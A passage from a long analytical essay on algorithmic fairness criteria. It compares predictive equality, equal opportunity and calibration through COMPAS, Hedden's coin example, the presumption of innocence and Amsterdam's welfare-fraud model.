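Castro judges the system fair despite the unequal false positive rates, because a man who doesn't need counselling can decline it. This is a convincing argument against requiring predictive equality. But the tool also misses a third of the women who would become violent, compared with a ninth of the men, and the women it misses can't choose counselling because they are never offered it. The example is therefore only weak evidence against requiring equal opportunity.

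In a second version, the court uses the predictions to deny bail, and it equalizes the false positive rates by holding women to a stricter standard. The court then jails some women who pose the same risk as men it would release. Castro calls this deeply unfair, and the case shows that satisfying predictive equality does not make a system fair. A supporter of the criterion can agree and say that the court should have raised the threshold for men instead, although more violent defendants would then go free.

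### Would anyone rather be in the other group?

In another argument, Long asks whether the people in the group with the higher error rate have grounds to complain. In the example, a teacher grades two sections of a course in which every paper deserves either an A or a B. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
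| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong Bs | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that got a B | 2/20 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in Section 1. Long replies that Filbert would have gained nothing by switching, because the teacher grades both sections the same way. If the teacher had been slightly harsher in Section 1 and given 12 Bs, three of them wrong, the false positive rate there would have been only 15%. Yet Filbert would then have had a reason to prefer Section 2, where the rate is 40%.

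Long generalises from this case. A higher false positive rate does not give people a reason to wish they belonged to the other group, so they cannot complain that the rate makes the procedure unfair to them. If nobody can make that complaint, the gap alone does not make the procedure unfair.

Whether Filbert should want to switch sections depends on how the teacher graded the papers. If the teacher ignores the section, a paper gets the same grade in either one, and Long is right. But then the A papers in Section 2 must look more like B papers than those in Section 1 do. The small number of A papers in Section 2 cannot explain the gap, because a teacher who ignored the section would give a B to the same share of equally convincing A papers in each. If the teacher instead expects weak work from Section 2 and marks it down, Filbert would have done better in Section 1, and the first premise is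 false.

COMPAS does not use race, so two defendants with the same record and the same answers get the same score. Its higher false positive rate for Black defendants means that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants more often had records and answers that produced a high-risk score. Long's argument shows that such a person would not have gained by changing race and keeping the same file. But a Black defendant might reasonably think that a white person who lived the same way would have had fewer encounters with the police and a shorter file. Loi and colleagues discuss a related objection, that race shapes a person's circumstances too deeply to be treated as a variable that can be changed on its own.

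This applies to false negatives too. A lender could tell a wrongly refused applicant that the same application would have failed whichever group it came from. The applicant could then ask why good borrowers in one group have worse-looking applications than good borrowers in the other.

### A hiring committee with equal error rates

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen uses Long's argument to challenge calibration, the standard Long wants to keep. A hiring committee assesses 500 men and 500 women. Past discrimination has kept women from gaining experience, so only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men. The committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified applicants of each sex. "Positive" here means "judged qualified".

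| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 of 180 | 18 of 20 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 of 320 | 48 of 480 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| PPV | 162/194 = 84% | 18/66 = 27% |

Researchers often test for bias in hiring by sending employers identical applications under male and female names. This committee would pass such a test, because changing an applicant's sex would not change its decision. Yet a man it approves is probably qualified, while a woman it approves probably isn't.

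Lippert-Rasmussen argues that three claims cannot all be true:

- A hiring process like this one is not unfairly biased, even though it lacks calibration.
- Hiring and criminal sentencing do not differ in whether a lack of calibration is unfair.
- A lack of calibration is unfair in sentencing.

Lippert-Rasmussen proposes giving up the third claim, at least where the lack of calibration comes from different base rates. Rejecting the first claim has odd results. Suppose the committee gave every man five extra points for being male, and approved men were still more likely to be qualified than approved women. If a lack of calibration were unfair to men, these men could still complain of bias against them, despite their bonus.

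Rejecting the second claim requires finding a relevant difference between hiring and sentencing. Lippert-Rasmussen considers several and argues against each. One is that a computer might make one decision and a committee the other, but if both reached the same verdict on every applicant, it would be strange to call only the computer unfair. Another is that sentencing harms people while hiring benefits them, but one could equally describe a short sentence as a benefit. A third is that the state sentences people, but it also hires them, and few would judge the committee differently if it worked for a ministry. These replies are good, but they rule out only the obvious candidates, and Lippert-Rasmussen does not claim to have proved that no difference exists.

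The committee and Filbert's teacher seem to support opposite conclusions because the two examples hold different things fixed. The teacher's Bs are equally reliable in both sections, so the error rates among A papers must differ. The committee is equally good at recognising qualified men and qualified women, so the reliability of its approvals must differ. In each case, the procedure seems fair if it ignores the group, and readers then accept whichever statistic is unequal. Both examples therefore support treating people alike when the evidence about them is the same, and neither shows that fairness requires equal error rates or calibration.

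That fits Lippert-Rasmussen's own conclusion in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) that equal error rates may not be the right standard either. The hiring case also gives no reason to prefer one error rate to the other, because it equalizes both.

### Hedden's coins

All the cases so far involve unequal base rates, which might explain the trouble. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a case without them. Each person receives a random coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to predict heads if the labeled chance is above 0.5. This method ignores which room a person is in, and no other method can be expected to do as well.

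Suppose room A ends up with 12 coins labeled 0.75 and 8 labeled 0.125, and room B with 10 labeled 0.6 and 10 labeled 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels indicate, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| PPV | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |

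Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria of fairness, and this predictor violates all of them except calibration. It does so because of infra-marginality, meaning that room B has more coins whose chance of heads is close to 0.5, and these are harder to predict. Since the predictor seems perfectly fair, Hedden concludes that none of the ten violated criteria is necessary for fairness, and that violating them is not even slightly unfair in itself. The example counts equally against predictive equality and equal opportunity, because the false positive rate and the false negative rate are both higher in room B.

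In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher discusses Viganò and colleagues' objection that the predictor gets each coin's own chance from its label, while real tools make predictions about one person from data about others. Fleisher answers by changing the example. A factory makes coins in batches, and someone labels each coin according to how earlier coins from its batch landed. The predictions then determine who receives a scarce good that society has decided to hand out by lottery. The predictor still seems fair, so the objection fails.

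A defender of equalized odds can give a better reply by revising the criterion. The usual version classifies people by what later happened, such as whether their coin landed heads, but the revised version uses what was already true when the decision was made, such as whether their coin was more likely than not to land heads. Hedden's predictor puts every coin on the correct side of 0.5, so under the revised version both error rates are zero in both rooms. For bail, the revised criterion would require defendants whose real risk is low enough for release to have the same chance of detention in every group. It would require the same for defendants whose real risk is too high.

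This version captures why someone might object to COMPAS even if its scores are calibrated. Poverty and heavy policing can make a low-risk person look dangerous on paper, and this happens more often in some groups than in others. When a court relies on such evidence, more low-risk members of those groups suffer because of a misleading record, even if the court applies one threshold and uses the best information it has. On this view, a procedure can be unfair because of facts the court cannot see, a claim Long rejects in the argument about thresholds.

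An auditor cannot check the revised criterion directly, because nobody can observe a defendant's real risk. The revision also does not resolve the problem of Long's caving trip, because a person's height is already settled when the organisers decide. Short men still face a 50% chance of exclusion and short women 20%, so anyone who accepts the revised criterion has to say that the trip is unfair to short men. Many people will find that conclusion hard to believe, though it is not absurd.

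Hedden's argument has limits. Race affects people's schooling, income and contact with the police, as Hedden acknowledges, whereas the rooms had no influence on which coins people received. Random assignment would also be very unlikely to produce a large gap between two large groups, so a gap like the one in Broward needs an explanation other than chance. And Hedden's conclusion is about predictions, not what people do with them. Hedden allows that the best response to an unjust outcome may be to keep the predictor and use different thresholds for different groups, which is what equalizing error rates usually involves.

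Hedden's support for calibration is also open to challenge. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all the coins in room A have a 10% chance of heads and all those in room B have a 30% chance. A predictor can then be calibrated only if it judges people by their room. Hedden is inclined to accept this and give up the rule that a predictor should ignore group membership. In Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring case, the same choice would mean demanding more from female applicants because they are women, which most people would call discrimination.

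Fleisher adds a counterexample to the claim that fairness requires calibration. A city must decide which houses need treatment for lead paint, which can poison children. Lead is more common in Black homeowners' houses, but treatment is cheap, so the city gives every house the maximum score of 10 and treats them all. A house with that score is more likely to contain lead if its owner is Black than if its owner is white, so the score is not calibrated across groups. Still, nobody has a reasonable complaint. The city's decisions do satisfy equalized odds, since it treats every house, with or without lead.

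### What to believe and what to do

Hellman argues that predictive parity and equal error rates answer different questions, so they are not rival standards of fairness. Two examples show why. A doctor recommends rabies treatment for a baby who almost certainly isn't infected, because a bat got into the house and untreated rabies kills. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should hold John liable in a civil suit but acquit him in a criminal trial. The juror's belief is the same in both courts, but the right action differs because a mistaken conviction is much worse than a mistaken finding of liability.

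Under predictive parity, a judge can decide how far to believe a label without knowing the defendant's race, but the criterion doesn't help the judge decide which mistakes to risk. Hellman thinks error rates are more relevant to fairness, since complaints of unfairness are mostly about how people are treated.

The two are harder to separate than this suggests. In Long's example of the misleading score of 8, a false belief about risk leads directly to harsher treatment of Black defendants. Hellman concedes that a lack of predictive parity can be unfair, but says that whether it is depends on the direction of the errors. An exam that measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's might give unprepared men good grades or well-prepared men bad ones, and we can't tell whether it treats men badly without knowing which mistakes it makes.

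Hellman does not ask for equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates. The measure Hellman proposes is the *ratio* of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which is a different requirement from either criterion:

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Group B | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Group C | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |

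Groups A and B have the same ratio, although both errors are three times as common in group B. Groups A and C satisfy predictive equality but have different ratios. Equalized odds does guarantee equal ratios, as long as the rates are not zero.

The case for comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups starts from the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The maxim can be read as a rule about evidence, such as "convict only if you are nearly certain", or as a rule about the balance of errors. If a court convicted white defendants only when it was nearly certain of their guilt, but Black defendants when guilt was merely likely, everybody would recognize this as racial discrimination. Hellman argues that using a different balance of errors for each race would also be discrimination.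 COMPAS produced more false positives than false negatives for Black defendants, and the reverse for white defendants.

Hellman then points out that infra-marginality undermines this argument, because error rates also depend on people far from the threshold. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, the balance of errors would change even if the court's standard stayed the same. Unequal ratios therefore do not prove that a court is applying different standards.

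Hellman's measure also differs from Blackstone's maxim in that it compares error rates rather than numbers of people. In ProPublica's data, there were 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and 0.8 among white defendants. The ratios of the false positive rate to the false negative rate are further apart, at 1.6 and 0.5. Rates are better for comparing groups with different base rates, but the maxim alone does not justify using them.

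Hellman still treats unequal ratios as a warning, even if the data are accurate. Suppose that prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, and a parole board keeps them in prison longer for that reason. The prediction may be correct, but the board makes them suffer again because of an earlier injustice.

Because the measure combines both error rates, it favours neither criterion. Reversing the labels inverts each ratio, so equal ratios stay equal.

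### When the rule itself is the problem

Castro suggests that predictive equality and calibration both fail because they test only formal fairness, which means applying a rule equally and impartially. A risk tool is meant to follow a rule such as "label as high-risk those who would be rearrested". Error rates show whether its mistakes in following that rule are spread evenly across groups, but not whether the rule is good. If police arrest Black people far more often than white people for the same offences, the rule is unfair however evenly the tool applies it. This criticism applies to both false positive and false negative rates, because both measure mistakes against the same rule.

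Castro illustrates the point with a second tool that predicts offences instead of arrests by correcting its scores for biased policing. Judged against arrest records, it would look miscalibrated, because Black defendants labelled low-risk would be rearrested more often than white defendants with the same label. Few people would call it unfair for that reason. A criterion that measures errors against actual offences would avoid the problem if data on those offences were available.

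Castro accepts that error rates can help detect unfairness. If a calibrated tool has unequal false positive rates, the groups probably differ in some underlying way, and the tool is concerning if it places extra burdens on the group that is already worse off. Castro thinks COMPAS is unfair for this reason. ProPublica's figures alone could not establish this, because someone still has to explain why the gap is wrong in this setting.

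In their 2025 paper on predictive policing, Loi and colleagues argue that Hellman's concern about adding to past injustice cannot explain why patrols based on past crime seem less fair than patrols based on camera footage. Both kinds of patrol expose innocent residents of poor minority neighbourhoods to more police stops, so both add to an earlier injustice.

Their own test is whether the evidence would still be informative in a just society, and they urge more caution about punishing people when it would not. They also compare two tools that predict reoffending. One uses income and postcode, and the other uses physical signs of stress that, in their example, reveal an impulsive temperament. Many people would find the first more troubling, though people have no control over either prediction. As with the patrols, equalizing either error rate would not answer the objection.

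Error rates are still relevant under their test. Innocent residents can object to frequent stops even if the evidence would have been just as good in a fairer society, and comparing false positive rates is a natural way to show how often such stops happen.

### Can both standards be kept?

Some philosophers would rather revise the standards than choose between them. Nielsen and Stewart weaken calibration so that it no longer conflicts with equal error rates. *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (Beigang 2023) revises both standards. Fleisher describes Beigang's method as a form of matching, which in general means comparing people from one group with similar people from the other. This is attractive because if the matched groups had the same base rate, the main source of the conflict would disappear.

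Fleisher objects that the method relies on idealised assumptions that often fail in practice, and that the revised standards still face the same kinds of counterexample. Matching in general also reveals little about how the tool treats a particular Black defendant if hardly any white defendants have a record like his, and differences in people's records may be part of the injustice. Beigang's proposal revises the error-rate criteria together, so it does not prioritise either false positives or false negatives.

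### Error rates as evidence

Fleisher proposes treating these criteria as evidence about fairness rather than as definitions of it. Fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence against a suspect, even though a murderer may wear gloves and an innocent person's weapon may be stolen. Unequal error rates can likewise be evidence of unfairness, even though some fair tools have them and some unfair tools do not. On this view, the counterexamples from Long, Hedden and Castro do not count against the criteria, since evidence can mislead in some cases and still be evidence.

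The strength of the evidence depends on what an auditor would expect to see if the tool were fair. Fleisher imagines a credit score that people use to judge whether they can afford a loan. A fair score should mean the same thing for Black and white users, so a lack of calibration would be evidence of unfairness. If the groups repay at different rates, the auditor should expect a calibrated score to have unequal false positive rates, so these would not be evidence of unfairness.

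Fleisher reads the COMPAS figures differently, arguing that the gap in false positive rates matters more than the evidence of fairness that calibration provides, because the question is who has to bear the burden of needless imprisonment. Fleisher also argues that in a just society the races would not have such different rates of rearrest, and a fair score could satisfy both standards.

This is persuasive as a judgement about American criminal justice, but less so about COMPAS. If a fair score would also have produced a large gap in Broward, given the base rates there, the gap is weak evidence about whether COMPAS made things worse. Fleisher allows for this by counting the criteria as evidence about the wider social system as well as the tool. An auditor still has to find out which of the two is at fault before deciding what to change.

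The account also applies to false negatives. A gap in false negative rates is stronger evidence of unfairness the less likely a fair tool would be to produce it. Lippert-Rasmussen similarly allows that unequal calibration can be evidence of bias. If men and women were equally qualified on average, a committee would probably be biased if its approval were a much weaker sign of merit for one sex than for the other.

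Treating error rates as evidence also changes how one should respond to a gap, because a developer who forces the rates to match may remove the evidence of unfairness without removing the unfairness. For example, a court could equalize false positive rates in Broward by raising white defendants' risk scores until it wrongly flagged 45% of the white defendants who would not reoffend, the same share as for Black defendants. More white defendants would go to jail for no good reason, and no Black defendant would be better off.

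## Reasons for equalizing one error rate rather than the other

If a gap in error rates between groups matters, because it is unfair in itself or a sign of some other unfairness, a court or lender has reason to close it. But closing the gaps in both false positive and false negative rates usually requires making worse decisions about the group it predicts better, which is a practical reason to close only one. Which one it should close depends on why each kind of error is objectionable, and some of the usual reasons support reducing errors rather than equalizing their rates.

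### How much harm each error does

It is natural to equalize the error that does more harm, but total harm also depends on how many people are at risk of each error. Suppose a missed tumour harms a patient ten times as much as an unnecessary scan. A ten-point gap between groups in the rate of missed tumours then creates ten times as much inequality, per patient at risk, as a ten-point gap in the rate of unnecessary scans. But if only one patient in a hundred has a tumour, the gap in scans does more harm in total, because 99 times as many patients are at risk of an unnecessary scan.

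A bigger difficulty is that severity is first of all a reason to make an error rare. In this invented example, each of two groups has 1,000 defendants who would not reoffend:

| Policy | False positive rate, group A | False positive rate, group B | Needless detentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current thresholds | 20% | 10% | 300 |
| Lower threshold for group B | 20% | 20% | 400 |
| Higher thresholds for both groups | 8% | 4% | 120 |

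Only the second policy satisfies predictive equality, and it is the worst of the three for the people the criterion is meant to protect. Someone who cares about needless detention because jail is terrible would choose the third policy as long as it did not release too many dangerous people, even though group A's false positive rate would still be twice group B's.

Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) describes several goals that avoid it, including making the worst-off group as well off as possible, giving that group's interests extra weight, and bringing every group up to a minimum standard. The paper also suggests requiring equality unless it leaves a group worse off than it would be with no fairness rule. Under this compromise, the court could cut group A's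 rate to 10% but could not raise group B's to 20%.

Severity also affects where to set a threshold, as in the utility calculation by Corbett-Davies and colleagues. Wheeler's *Setting the threshold for bail decisions* compares the costs in dollars, and neither calculation is meant to equalize error rates. If a crime costs society $10,000 on average, detaining someone with a 30% risk of committing one makes sense only if detention costs less than $3,000.

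The same error may do more harm in one group than in another, as with loans refused to poor applicants, and equal error rates then leave unequal harm. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) point out in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* that unnecessary medical treatment is worse for people who are already in poor health.

The case for equality is stronger when the total burden is hard to reduce. If a city's fraud investigators will carry out 1,000 checks a year regardless, and the evidence is poor, many innocent people will be checked under any policy. The city must still decide how to divide those checks among groups, and that decision matters because being checked can seriously harm an innocent person.

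### The presumption of innocence

Criminal courts have a traditional reason to worry more about false positives than false negatives. The Cato Institute's *Blackstone's Ratio* links the presumption of innocence to Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A wrongful detention resembles a wrongful conviction, so the maxim seems to favour predictive equality over equal opportunity.

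Blackstone's maxim alone doesn't justify predictive equality, because it concerns the balance between the two errors and not how they are distributed across groups. A court could free ten guilty people for every innocent person it convicts, and the innocent people it convicts could all belong to one minority. To justify predictive equality, one must add that the state owes the presumption of innocence equally to each person. That is plausible for trials, because the presumption protects innocent Black defendants less if they are twice as likely to be convicted as innocent white ones.

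The presumption of innocence is harder to apply to future crimes than to past ones. The law still presumes that a defendant awaiting trial is innocent of the charge, but a risk tool predicts a different crime, which nobody has committed yet. The law could extend the presumption by requiring courts to assume that people will not offend unless there is very strong evidence that they will. If a needless detention is ten times as bad as a missed crime, a court should detain someone only if their risk is above 10/11, or about 91%. About 20% of the people COMPAS labeled higher-risk for violence had a new arrest for a violent crime, so the label alone could hardly ever justify detention under that standard.

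The 25% threshold that Corbett-Davies and Goel used as an example implies that a missed violent crime is three times as bad as a needless detention, which is almost the opposite of Blackstone's ratio. A court that uses this threshold has abandoned the ratio, so it can't cite it as a reason to equalize false positive rates.

The presumption of innocence may also protect too many people to justify equalizing false positive rates in particular. A defendant who will commit a crime next month is still innocent of it today. If it is wrong to jail people for future crimes, it is wrong even when the prediction is correct, but the false positive rate doesn't count people who were correctly predicted to offend. This objection supports limits on detention as a whole.

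Defenders of pretrial detention can reply that it is not punishment. A health authority may isolate a traveller who has a 20% chance of carrying a dangerous disease without accusing them of wrongdoing. If detention is like quarantine, the presumption of innocence no longer applies, and the case for predictive equality has to rest on the burden of being locked up. The presumption probably carries over only in a weaker form, which requires the state to have good evidence before it confines anyone. That requirement affects how high the threshold should be for everybody. The presumption is irrelevant to lending, because refusing a loan is not a punishment.

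### Who has a claim to the better decision?

Another argument starts from what people deserve. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) use the idea from political philosophy that a person's prospects should depend on what they are accountable for, not on circumstances such as race or family background. They define a person's advantage as what the person gets minus what they should get.

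Suppose loan applicants are accountable for whether they would repay. Someone who would repay should get a loan, worth 1, and someone who would default should get nothing.

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 0 | −1 |
| Would default | +1 | 0 |

One sense of equality of opportunity requires equally deserving people to have the same chances of each result in every group. If all repayers count as equally deserving, lenders must refuse the same share of them in each group, which is equal opportunity. If all defaulters count as equally deserving too, lenders must approve the same share of them in each group, which is predictive equality. The argument therefore supports equalizing both error rates, which is called equalized odds, and gives no reason to prefer equalizing one over the other.

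To choose, one has to decide whose treatment matters. Baumann and colleagues make this an explicit step by asking who has a moral claim to the benefit. If only repayers do, fairness requires their average benefit to be equal across groups. Let a be the value of an approval to a repayer and r the value of a refusal. The average benefit among a group's repayers is then

a × TPR + r × (1 − TPR) = r + (a − r) × TPR.

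If a and r differ from each other but each is the same in every group, the average benefits are equal exactly when the true positive rates are, so equal opportunity follows. For detention, the people with a claim are those who would not reoffend. If being detained has value d and going free has value f, their average benefit is f + (d − f) × FPR, and predictive equality follows in the same way. One principle can therefore support both criteria, each in the setting where it was first proposed.

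Baumann and colleagues say that to use this argument for equal opportunity between men and women, a lender has to assume that a loan is worth the same to everyone, that people who would default have no claim, and that equality is worth having even if it leaves both sexes worse off. They think all three assumptions are open to dispute.

"Equal expected benefit" is a clear standard only when a decision makes the same difference to both groups, or when someone has first decided whether to count gains from approval or losses from refusal. Suppose that a loan makes twice as much difference to poor repayers as to rich ones, and the lender approves 80% of rich repayers. If approval counts as a gain of 1 for a rich repayer and 2 for a poor one, equal average gains require the lender to approve only 40% of poor repayers, which few people would defend. If refusal instead counts as a loss of 1 for a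 rich repayer and 2 for a poor one, equal average losses require the lender to approve 90% of poor repayers.

### Can people deserve something for what they have not done yet?

An applicant who would repay a loan has not repaid it yet, so it is odd to say that the repayment earns them anything. Perhaps they deserve the loan for a trait they have now, such as being careful with money. But two equally careful people can have different outcomes if one loses a job next year.

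Heidari and colleagues discuss drink-driving, where the law treats equally dangerous drivers alike although only a few of them crash. Who crashes is a matter of luck, and people are not accountable for that. By the same reasoning, two borrowers with the same risk have the same claim to a loan, even if only one would repay. Heidari and colleagues prove that if people are accountable for their predicted outcome, and the true outcome is what benefits or harms them, a version of equality of opportunity requires both labels to be equally reliable in every group. That resembles the standard Northpointe defended, so arguments about what people deserve can support either side of the COMPAS dispute.

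The comparison with drink-driving is limited because drivers choose to drink, while a defendant may have a high risk score because of age or because the police patrol their street. Heidari and colleagues' other example avoids this problem. An online course predicts from students' study habits whether they will pass an exam, and students are largely responsible for how they study. However, few scores used in courts or banks rely only on things people choose.

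Actual outcomes are no safer a basis for judging what people deserve. Heidari and colleagues warn that outcomes may reflect past injustice, and Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, distinguish people's innate potential from the abilities they develop. Someone whose bad schooling led to badly paid work may be unable to repay a loan. Equal opportunity gives that person no claim, even though the injustice was not their fault.

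One remedy would be to select people from each group at the same rate whenever injustice explains the difference between groups. Hertweck and colleagues reject this as a general rule. Weerts and colleagues give an example in which a group gets a disease more often because it has poor access to healthy food. If doctors treated the same share of every group, they would have to leave some sick members of that group untreated. Victims of an injustice may have a strong claim to help but no claim to the particular decision that a classifier makes. For example, someone who went to a bad school would be poorly compensated by a loan they cannot repay.

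A better argument may leave out what people deserve. Courts detain people to prevent crimes, and detaining someone who would commit none prevents nothing. Likewise, refusing a loan to someone who would repay it saves the lender nothing. These people can complain that their burden served no purpose, even if they had done nothing to earn better treatment. Since the complaint comes from people harmed by errors, it supports predictive equality for detention and equal opportunity for lending.

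Detention is meant to reduce a risk, so it can serve a purpose even when the defendant would have done no harm, just as fire insurance is useful in a year without a fire. But people who buy insurance protect themselves, whereas a detained defendant bears a burden to protect others. If some innocent people have to bear that burden, it seems unfair for most of them to come from one group. This is a reason for equal rates and not just lower ones, and it is the best reason for focusing on errors against the person. It still does not justify jailing more people from one group just to make the rates equal.

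### Victims, lenders and taxpayers

The utility-based account counts benefits and harms only for the people subject to the decision. Victims, lenders and taxpayers also lose when a classifier errs in someone's favour, so one might think their interests support equalizing that error instead.

The losses caused by wrongly favorable decisions are mostly not a reason to equalize the rate of those errors across groups. A city loses the same amount whether it pays €1,000 to an ineligible man or an ineligible woman, and the same is true of a lender's bad loans. Such losses are a reason to limit the total, which may justify a court or bank in not giving the benefit of the doubt to everyone who might be innocent or creditworthy.

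Crime victims have a stronger claim than banks to protection from prediction errors, since being robbed is worse for a person than a bad loan is for a bank. But equal false negative rates would not protect victims' communities equally, as the COMPAS figures showed.

An outsider's interests support equal opportunity more directly when the tool is supposed to detect that outsider's need, as in child protection.

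### When one decision is both a burden and a benefit

The auditors' rule of thumb is to equalize false positive rates for burdens and false negative rates for benefits. It works well when a positive prediction has the same kind of effect on everyone, as when it leads to detention. It is less useful for tools that predict child abuse or neglect, such as the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Makhlouf and colleagues describe. A high score may lead to an investigation, which is a burden for the parents but may protect the child. Auditors applying the rule would choose predictive equality if they focused on the burden to the parents, and equal opportunity if they focused on the benefit to the child.

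Suppose that such a tool has these error rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families without abuse that are flagged | 30% | 15% |
| Families with abuse that are missed | 20% | 40% |

Suppose innocent parents in group A are twice as likely to be investigated as those in group B, while abused children in group B are twice as likely to get no help as those in group A. Both the parents and the children have a serious complaint, and neither error is good for the whole family.

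Which error rate to equalize may depend on the stage of a child welfare case. When staff decide whether to visit a home, a mistaken visit is unpleasant but can usually be corrected, while a missed case may leave a child in danger for years. That favours equal false negative rates. When a court decides whether to take a child away, a false positive harms the child as well as the parents, so the case for predictive equality is much stronger. Both criteria are hard to check with the available records. Makhlouf and colleagues report that people in Allegheny County call the child abuse hotline about non-white families at a much higher rate than about white ones. A false negative rate calculated from those reports also leaves out abused children whom nobody reported.

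In some medical cases, the benefit and the burden fall on the same person. Weerts and colleagues describe a preventive treatment with severe side effects for a deadly disease. It helps patients who would otherwise get the disease and harms those who would not, so patients have reason to fear both errors.

Baumann and colleagues quantify a similar case, in which a new drug cures a cancer but gives some patients side effects that need further treatment. Over the next year, untreated patients lose the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life, treated patients without side effects lose nothing, and treated patients with side effects lose 0.8 years. Withholding the drug from someone who would tolerate it therefore adds 0.4 years to that patient's loss, and so does giving it to someone who would not tolerate it.

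Here the two errors are equally severe, so severity gives no reason to equalize one rate rather than the other, and two groups can suffer equal harm even if their error rates differ. Suppose that a hospital wrongly gives the drug to 12 of the 60 people in one group of 100 who would not tolerate it, and makes no other mistakes in that group. In a second group of 100, its only mistake is to withhold the drug from 12 of the 60 who would tolerate it. Each group loses 4.8 healthy years, but the first has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of zero, while the second has the reverse. Weerts and colleagues argue more generally that when both errors harm the person, it may be more sensible to compare the total harm in each group than to choose an error rate to equalize.

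### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam faced this choice when it developed Smart Check, a model that predicted which welfare applications needed investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. According to the city's figures, more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

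The rule of thumb seems to support predictive equality, but false negatives could also hurt applicants, because someone who wrongly receives benefits may have to pay them back. The city expected the model to spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and to save €2.4 million. *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official entry for the model, lists keeping welfare affordable and reducing unnecessary investigations among the model's aims.

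The city decided that wrongful investigations were the error to equalize. However, it did not use the false positive rate. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, it used the false positive *share*, which divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group. For the first version of the model, the figures by nationality were:

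| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, among all applicants) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged, among those flagged) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False negative rate (not flagged, among those who needed investigation) | 56% | 41% |

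(The last row follows from the others.)

The gap on the city's measure is 4 points, while the gap in false positive rates is 18. The two are connected by a simple formula:

false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group that needs no investigation.

That last share was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7% and these figures had stayed the same, the non-Dutch false positive rate would still have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. Amsterdam could therefore meet its standard while non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong in their applications were 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as their Dutch counterparts.

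Only people who need no investigation can be wrongly investigated, and the false positive rate measures their risk of it. Predictive equality was therefore the better choice if the aim was to protect them equally. The false positive share suits a city that sees wrongful investigations as a burden on whole communities.

The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city tried to correct the nationality gap by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had needed investigation, it gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones, and it did the reverse for cases that had not. Afterwards, the false positive shares of the two groups were almost the same. The gap in their false discovery rates grew, as expected when base rates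 differ, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

In mid-2023, the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. An employee checked each flag before a full investigation began. The direction of the errors turned out to be the reverse of the first model's:

| | First model | Pilot of the corrected model | Caseworkers without a model |
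|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Dutch |
| Sex wrongly flagged more often | Men | Women | Women |

Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. With so few applications, some of this gap could be due to chance. If the city had wrongly flagged 122 of 800 women and 100 of 800 men, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in nine even if the model's underlying false positive rate were the same for both sexes. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was hardly better than they were at finding the applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for flagging was too low, which would explain the extra flags but not the new gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

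The model had met the city's fairness standard fairly well on test data, but the result did not hold for new applicants. The city ended the project in November 2023 and went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions had shown a similar pattern of errors in the city's own tests.

Some of the people the standard was meant to protect had rejected the whole approach. The Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates, wrote in 2022 that the experiment should stop. It argued that using an algorithm was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. This is an example of the severity argument, because the council wanted less intrusion and would not have been satisfied by spreading it equally across groups.

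### Which errors does the public want to equalize?

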